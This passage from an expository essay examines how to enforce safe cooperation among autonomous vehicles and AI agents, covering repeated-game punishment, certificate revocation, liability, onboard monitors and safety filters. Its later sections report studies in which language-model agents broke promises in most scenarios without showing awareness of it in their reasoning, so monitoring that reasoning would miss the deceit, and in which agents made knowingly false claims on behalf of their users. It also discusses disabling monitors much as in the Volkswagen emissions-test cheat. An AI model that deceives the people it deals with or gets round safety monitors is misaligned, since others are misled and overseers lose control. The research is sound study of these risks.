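Spot checks work better against fleets than against private owners. If one company's cars all run the same dishonest program and make 10,000 crossings a day, inspectors who check one crossing in 1,000 will almost certainly detect a violation on the first day. They can then examine the program and penalize the company for every car that runs it.

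### Meeting again

Agents that expect to meet again can punish one another without an inspector. Suppose that departing once gains an agent g, and that the others then stop cooperating, which costs it L in every later encounter. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to the next encounter. It reflects both the agent's patience and the chance that the two will meet again and recognise each other. Departing doesn't pay if

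g < δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL / (1 − δ)

which is the same as δ > g / (g + L). If g is 0.20 and L is 0.10, δ must exceed two thirds.

Strangers on a road have little to lose by cheating each other. If two drivers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting again, the future loss from cheating is worth about 0.00001 euros, against a gain of 0.20 euros. Now suppose the cars of two large fleets meet 1,000 times a day, and one company cheats for a whole day before its rival notices. It gains 200 euros and then loses 100 euros a day. If it values each day at 99.9% of the day before, the future loss is worth 99,900 euros. The same long relationship would also make it easier for the two fleets to collude against everyone else.

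Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play repeated rounds of an online driving game. Each player's car met an automated car at a one-lane bridge 20 times, and players earned more the sooner they crossed. For 18 players, the automated car always backed off when the player forced their way onto the bridge. For the other 37, it also backed off, but retaliated in the next round by driving onto the bridge first and blocking it for 18 seconds.

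The punishment caused delay but never a crash. It limited the human's reward for the round to at most 2 cents. In the simplified game used to design the punishment, going first normally earned about 12 cents and going second about 10. A human who pushed in to go first therefore gained about 2 cents but lost at least 8 in the next round, so pushing in was profitable only if the chance of another round was below about one in four.

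Among the players who had pushed in, most of those who faced retaliation stopped after a few rounds, while those in the other group continued much longer. The car also sounded its horn, so retaliation may not explain the whole difference. To retaliate on a real road, the automated car would have to recognise the same driver later and block a bridge that other people might need.

Cooperation among strangers is possible in theory. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain it without records or communication, even if they never know whom they are facing. This can work by contagion, where a player who has been cheated starts cheating too, so everyone cooperates for fear of setting off a collapse.

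Such a system is fragile because a single car that always pushes in can start the collapse. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020) shows that anonymous strangers can't sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if some players might always take the same action. Cooperation can fail even when players are identifiable. Their *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022) finds that large groups can't sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even when the group can reward those who do. I would be surprised if cooperation were any easier on public roads, where some cars are broken and some drivers are reckless.

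If agents share a record of each other's behaviour, breaking an agreement can count against an agent in later encounters, even with agents it has never met. Wunderlich, in *Episodic Encounters Featuring Unfamiliar Players*, proposes that vehicles agree on a detailed plan before they cross, and that a group of organisations keeps a trust report on each vehicle. A vehicle that strays from its plan loses trust, even if it hits nothing. Suppose a bad report costs a car 0.10 euros in each of its next 300 encounters, or 30 euros in total. If one departure in 100 is detected, the expected loss from each departure is 0.30 euros, which is enough to deter a car that would gain 0.20 euros. Wunderlich's organisation has demonstrated the idea with small rovers in a laboratory. Conditions in a city would be very different, because companies would have a reason to dispute every bad report.

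### Signed messages and revoked certificates

A record is useful only if cars can't send messages in one another's names. Security designs for vehicle radio therefore give each car digital certificates, and the car signs every message. A valid signature shows that a certified device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true.

*Misbehaviour detection* looks for signed messages that are false. For example, a car might claim to be standing still but report positions 0.7 metres apart in messages sent a tenth of a second apart, which implies a speed of 7 m/s. The car could also falsify its positions to match its claimed speed, but cameras and radar on nearby cars could contradict them. Those cars can report the false messages to an authority, which can revoke the sender's certificates so that others ignore its messages.

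Deciding which cars to revoke is hard. Suppose that 100 cars in a million lie, and that a test catches 99% of liars but flags one honest car in 1,000. It flags 99 liars and about 1,000 honest cars, so more than nine in ten flagged cars are honest. Requiring two flags would remove nearly all the false alarms if errors were independent, but a faulty sensor may make the same mistake twice. A company could also send false reports about its rivals, so the authority shouldn't treat 50 reports from one fleet as 50 independent reports.

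After revocation, other cars ignore a car's messages, but it can still drive into the junction. The authority will also usually act long after the half second in which a late lie can cause a crash.

### Blame and liability

Fines, trust reports and lawsuits all depend on deciding who broke the agreement. Precise rules, like those in the behavioural contract of Cai and colleagues, make this easier. Suppose car D loses a conflict with car C and has to brake, but drives on and hits C. D has broken its guarantee and violated C's assumption that losers brake, so D is to blame. If the records show that both cars followed the protocol, one of the physical or communication assumptions must have failed, and investigators can look at the brakes or the radio.

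Cai's definition of blame applies only after a bad result, whereas Wunderlich's comparison of plans with actual paths can identify fault without a crash. I think identifying fault before a crash is much more useful for deterrence, because a driver who follows too closely may do so thousands of times before hitting anyone, and each time is a chance to detect the short gap.

Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, describe a similar choice between controlling behaviour and controlling outcomes. Checking behaviour requires frequent measurements, but it is predictable and suits tasks with clear rules, such as stopping at a red light. Judging outcomes requires fewer measurements and leaves engineers free to find better methods, so it suits complicated manoeuvres such as merging.

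Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, mostly depends on outcomes. Suppose a shortcut in a company's software saves it 0.20 euros per trip and kills someone once in 10 million trips. If the company must pay 5 million euros for each death, the shortcut costs it 0.50 euros per trip on average, so it has a reason to leave the shortcut out before anyone is hurt. If victims can prove fault in only one case in three, the average cost falls to 0.17 euros per trip, and the company profits from the shortcut.

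In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 spares victims that difficulty by making the insurer pay for harm caused by an insured automated vehicle that was driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. But insurance also protects the company from the cost of its own shortcuts unless riskier software leads to higher premiums or successful claims against it.

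### Why punishment can't restore the guarantee

A penalty for delay can leave everyone roughly where they would have been, because if B takes A's turn, B can pay A for the lost time. A penalty after a fatal crash cannot compensate the person killed or undo the violation of the safety property.

Deterrence can make collisions rarer. Suppose fines reduce departures from one in 100 encounters to one in 100,000, and one departure in 100 causes a crash. A billion encounters then lead to about 100 crashes instead of 100,000. The safety guarantee still doesn't hold, because the proof assumes that every car obeys every time. Penalties also don't prevent some departures, such as those of a malicious driver, a car with a broken sensor, or a company about to go bankrupt.

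Keeping the original guarantee requires something that stops the unsafe act before it happens.

### Blocking the act beforehand

An onboard monitor sits between a car's driving program and its brakes, steering and motor. The monitor checks each command and replaces it with the backup plan if the command would make that plan unsafe.

Suppose car B doesn't have the turn and approaches the crossing at 14 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 12.25 metres to stop. The monitor checks commands ten times a second. At 13.5 metres from the line, B's program issues a command to keep the same speed. Doing so for another tenth of a second would leave 12.1 metres, which is too little, so the monitor brakes immediately, however much B's owner would gain by going first.

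Railways already use this approach. Positive train control automatically brakes a train if its driver is about to take it further than it has permission to go. US law requires the system on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous goods. Trains are easier to control than cars, since they can't swerve and the railway decides which of them may use each stretch of track.

Software networks can use monitors too. In *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, Bocchi, Chen and colleagues develop a mathematical theory of monitors that make communication between programs safe. These monitors can work by checking messages alone, whereas a car's monitor must also model the physics correctly.

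The monitor also needs information about whose turn it is. Other cars could lie about this in their messages, so a signed booking from an intersection manager would be a safer source.

Monitors move the incentive problem from the driving program to the monitor. A company that wants shorter following distances could weaken its monitor's braking assumptions, or switch the monitor off outside official tests. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel engines, using software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Independent parties would therefore need to set the monitor's limits, lock its software against changes, and test cars on ordinary roads. Every car also needs a monitor, because B's monitor protects A from B but not from C.

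### What the rules require in the air and on the road

Large passenger aircraft must use a common protocol for avoiding collisions. International standards require an airborne collision avoidance system on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend, whichever airlines they fly for.

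The protocol still works only if the crews follow it. In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The collision avoidance system had told the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but the airliner's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Nobody was acting out of self-interest. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the system even when a controller says otherwise.

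European Union Regulation 2021/664 has applied to drones since January 2023, but only in areas that member states designate as "U-space". Much as with booking space at a junction, operators there need an authorisation for each flight, and service providers check that the flight doesn't conflict with those already authorised.

Road rules are looser. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in countries that apply it, limits how closely a manufacturer can let its cars follow the car in front. At 60 km/h the minimum gap is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. But the regulation governs each car separately and doesn't give cars from different makers a way to negotiate.

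In 2017, the US federal road safety agency proposed requiring all new cars to broadcast their position and speed in a common format, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Even that rule would not have required cars to agree on who goes first.

Texas requires automated vehicles to be capable of obeying traffic law and to carry a recording device. Traffic law determines who has right of way at most junctions and settles many other encounters, and a recording can help establish blame after a crash. But neither requirement would have determined which of the Waymo, the Zoox and the Cybercab in Austin should reverse.

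## Do the guarantees hold for agents that have learned their behaviour?

Game theory assumes that agents have known goals and choose the best of a fixed set of strategies. Many robots and experimental driving programs don't fit that description because they learn their behaviour through training. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. The resulting behaviour is its *policy*. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each has to adapt to the others.

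Penalising each collision in the reward discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out, even if training works perfectly. The policy with the highest reward still takes any risk that raises its reward on average, as car F did when it shortened its braking gap.

Training also works less well in unfamiliar places. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained simulated cars on either a roundabout or a crossing. Under the safest policies, cars collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 0.59 times per kilometre on the other.

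### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter*, or *shield*, uses a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to check each action a learned policy proposes. It replaces unsafe actions, often with the closest safe one. The onboard monitor described earlier plays the same role for an ordinary driving program.

Some shields instead remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds. Its software calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a set threshold. The paper reports that an agent trained without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout training.

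A filter can also run during training, so agents can learn without crashing. In an early test, Cai, Cao and colleagues trained two simulated patrol robots for 25,000 episodes with filters and 25,000 without (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, 2021). The robots had 12,634 collisions without filters and none with them.

If the filter's model is right, its guarantee holds whatever the policy has learned, including selfish behaviour. But the model has to include assumptions about the other agents, which may not have filters.

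### Which filters need the others to have one

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a filter that protects only one car as it approaches a crossing without signals. The filter must prevent a collision with another car however that car brakes or accelerates, even though information about it arrives late. The filter intervenes earlier when the delay is longer.

A filter this cautious can rule out useful behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example like the crossing of A and B. Each agent can go or wait, and the only unsafe outcome is both going. If each filter permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent is ever allowed to go. But if B's filter guarantees that B waits, A's filter can let A go.

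Adalat and colleagues' method checks sets of such promises in advance, then learns which set earns the team the most. This suits agents with one owner. If rival companies owned A and B, each would prefer the set in which the other's car promises to wait, and maximising the team's total wouldn't satisfy both.

In a line of cars, even the basic guarantee of not hitting the car in front can depend on the other cars. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to build a separate filter for each of ten cars, but couldn't do it for a car with another behind it. In their model, a car hit from behind loses control as it comes to a halt, so it can't guarantee that it won't hit the car in front.

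The solution was to design each filter on the assumption that the car behind has one too. The filters don't need to communicate, and computing them took seconds instead of hours. However, if one owner removes a filter, every car ahead loses its guarantee, because each guarantee depends on the one behind it.

Xu and colleagues' filter also relies on the other cars. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and route, and each filter predicts where nearby cars would stop if they all braked. The filters then limit how much of the remaining room each car may use.

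Suppose two cars would stop with 1 metre to spare beyond the required clearance. At the setting used in the main tests, they may together use half of that metre in the next step, say 25 centimetres each. If one car uses its 25 centimetres but the other uses 90, they exceed the spare metre by 15 centimetres, and braking no longer preserves the clearance. The proof therefore requires every car to run the filter and broadcast truthfully.

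### Collisions with and without a filter

When every car did so, the filter worked well. Xu and colleagues took ten policies that drove fast and collided often, and ran them in 60 one-minute simulations with 12 or 16 cars. Without a filter, the cars hit one another or the edge of the lane 1.39 times per kilometre. With it, they had no collisions, and the number of cars reaching their exits rose from 0.87 to 1.20 per second.

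Filters that looked only one step ahead still allowed 0.25 to 1.22 collisions per kilometre. They sometimes let a car reach a position where no available braking or steering met the safety condition. Xu and colleagues' filter avoids this by keeping full braking available as a backup, as *Rules of the Road* does.

They also replayed recorded traffic on a German roundabout, replacing all 1,264 human-driven vehicles with filtered ones. The filtered vehicles had no collisions over 115 kilometres, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds.

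The vehicles saved most of this time by entering the roundabout sooner, partly because the filter ignores right of way. It permits any entry it can show to be safe, even if a car already on the roundabout has to brake. Human drivers were equally likely to enter or wait when the next car was 3.9 seconds away, compared with 1.4 seconds for the trained policies. The filter therefore prevented collisions without preserving the usual order, and a self-interested car could use it to push in safely. If a human were driving the car that had to brake, the proof would no longer apply. Xu and colleagues leave such mixed traffic to future work.

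### Robots with opposing rewards

Xu and colleagues' cars earned rewards for their own progress, but not for holding others up. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested filters in a game where one robot's gain is the other's loss. Two simulated four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot moving faster towards the other is at fault in a collision.

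The table shows the percentage of games in which a robot broke one of these safety rules. Each figure comes from 31,200 games against opponents, some with filters and some without.

| How the robot learned to be safe | No filter | Filter added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training games ended at a violation | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 24.1% | 10.8% |
| Limit on expected violations | 34.7% | 15.7% |
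| Penalty adjusted during training | 30.9% | 8.5% |

A robot trained with the filter from the start broke the rules in 10.0% of games, a figure that counts collisions, falls and exits from the field together. Violations remained because the filter was learned by trial and error and only approximates a perfect one.

Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result for perfect filters. If both robots have one, any equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe strategies, so neither robot could do better by switching to another safe strategy. The theorem doesn't rule out a robot gaining by removing its filter.

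In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding a filter to robots trained in games that ended whenever a violation occurred cut their win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and hardly changed the share of games without a violation. These robots kept proposing actions that the filter had to override. Robots trained with the filter won 77.5% of their games. A company may therefore be tempted to switch off a filter it added at the end of development, but it has much less to gain by switching off one it used in training.

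Training against competitors can also make agents safer without a filter. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found 50% fewer collisions in simulated drone races when drones learned together than when they learned alone or independently. But in one real race against a human champion, two of the trained drones hit each other.

### Language-model agents and broken promises

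An agent built on a large language model, such as one that negotiates deliveries for a company or arranges meetings for an employee, receives its task in ordinary language and may have to work out much of its goal from context. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, where they fail to cooperate despite having compatible goals; conflict, where different goals prevent cooperation; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways that harm others. The failures to agree that Berdoz and colleagues observed, described earlier, were miscoordination.

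In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep promises when their interests conflict. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six standard games with three to five players. In one game, each player can take up to five fish from a shared lake, and the fish stock collapses if the total catch is too high.

Suppose four players promise to catch two fish each and the lake can bear a total catch of ten. One player can catch four without causing a collapse if the others keep their promises. If all four reason this way, they catch 16 and the lake collapses.

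Each player in the experiment had an assigned public promise. The model saw all the promises, then privately chose what to do, with no penalty for breaking its own. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. In two-choice games, they did so more than 70% of the time when it was profitable. Most of their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise, so monitoring it for deceit would miss many cases.

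These results come from single rounds, and the models hadn't chosen the promises themselves. They might treat their own promises differently, or behave better if they expected to meet again. Still, the results give a designer little reason to rely on an unenforced promise.

### Agents working for different people

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) sets up a more realistic conflict in a simulated company. Four employees ask their personal agents to divide up two tasks. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take one task each. One task involves working with Bob, whom both want to avoid because he has harassed them. The agents learn this from private messages that they must not reveal, while another agent keeps asking for reasons.

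Each agent can give a false reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give up the task its employee prefers. This resembles the game of chicken, because if neither agent yields, one task has nobody to do it.

Taraz and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

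- 41 made claims that contradicted what they had read, usually about who was suited to a task or available.
- 66 made no false claim but misled the others by presenting a different consideration as their reason.
- 28 did neither. Most of these simply declined to explain.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive, but 41 made false claims, and 20 of those had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false before making it. In a related test, instructing agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce false claims. With the instruction, 30 of 100 agents made them, compared with 28 without it.

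Instructions about confidentiality had a much larger effect. Without any, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong one to 1%. But the share of agents that didn't deceive anyone fell from 38% without a confidentiality instruction to about 20% with either one.

The agents rarely accepted a neutral way to settle the dispute. They usually refused a coin toss, and in one of the two runs where they held one, the losing agent kept claiming the task. Some agents offered favours, such as help with a review, without asking the employee who would have to do the work. Only one of these offers seems to have helped persuade the other agent to yield.

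Neither experiment tested collusion directly. The closest evidence comes from runs in which Alice and Carol had already discussed their shared wish to avoid Bob. This shared interest made their agents friendlier. Of 105 runs in which Alice's agent read that discussion and then wrote to Carol's, 74 included a cooperative gesture. In 26 others, Alice's agent still competed, urging Carol's to take the task with Bob and making no such gesture.

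All the results come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the rates apply elsewhere. The agents also had a serious reason to hold out. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent acting for someone may misreport without being told to, which is a problem for any protocol that assigns turns or tasks based on what agents say.

### When agents don't act in their own interest

Mechanism design deals with misreports by making it in each agent's interest to report truthfully, which helps only if agents respond to incentives. Under Vickrey's rule, an agent that opens with a low bid, as if haggling, may lose a turn to a car that values it less, even though the rule is still strategyproof.

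Experiments suggest that such mistakes are plausible. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that language-model agents don't exploit private information in bargaining the way game theory predicts. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people exploited models by being persistent and models conceded where a human would have held out. These studies concern bargaining, so they don't show how often models would misjudge a strategyproof auction.

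Persuasion is a particular problem because a strategyproof rule doesn't stop other agents from talking an agent out of bidding truthfully. The simplest solution is to keep the language model out of the auction. If truthful bidding is always best, a few lines of ordinary code can submit the owner's value unchanged.

This solution requires the owner to have a definite value in mind. An agent that has to infer the value of a turn from its owner's messages might say it would pay 3 euros to go first but would accept 1 euro to wait. Both statements may be sincere, but the proof for VCG payments assumes one fixed value. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, reports that language-model agents have trouble updating their beliefs and acting on them consistently.

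Learned behaviour also changes how fines work. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, pF > g, a one-in-a-million chance of a huge fine is equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fine a thousand times smaller, but the two are not equivalent for an agent that learns only from experience. If the agent cheats at 10,000 crossings during training, it receives about ten fines when the chance is one in a thousand. When the chance is one in a million, it has a 99% probability of never being fined, so it learns that cheating carries no penalty. Its developer could correct this by deducting the average fine from the reward each time the agent cheats, but would do so only if it wanted the agent to stop.

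### Guarantees that don't depend on good choices

A proof that every equilibrium is safe gives little assurance about agents that don't reach one. Brorholt and colleagues make this objection to rational verification, since learned agents don't always act optimally. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example from simulated merging. No collisions occurred in 500 runs when selected cars followed the equilibrium or a standard model of human driving. When those cars kept a constant speed instead, about 3% of runs had collisions.

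Software can block an action whether the agent attempting it is rational, confused or malicious, just as a barrier across a road stops any driver. A booking system that refuses to give the same slot to two agents prevents double bookings, however badly the agents bargain. Filters can also provide this kind of protection, provided every vehicle the proof covers has a working one.

Nothing in *Trilemma* forced the agents to fill both tasks. If the company's system had assigned the data scientists at random at the deadline, every run would have ended with both tasks staffed. But Alice or Carol would have had to work with a man who had harassed her. An enforced rule protects only what its designer included, so the designer here would also need to let employees object in confidence.

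*VACS* (2026) applies filters to the reasoning steps of language-model agents. A checking program rejects any proposed step that breaks the rules, and if no step passes, the agent does nothing. This protects safety but can undermine liveness. As in the line of cars, each filter's guarantee also depends on the other agents respecting their own filters.

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications and concluded that coordination by large general-purpose models still lacks verifiable real-time safety guarantees. They think language models could interpret scenes and negotiate, while separate planning and verification systems handle safety-critical control. Two cars could then negotiate who goes first while filters check their movements. If one car agreed to wait but went first anyway, a filter like Xu and colleagues' would stop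 it only if going was unsafe. To make the car keep to the agreement, the designer would have to add the agreed order to the conditions the filter enforces.
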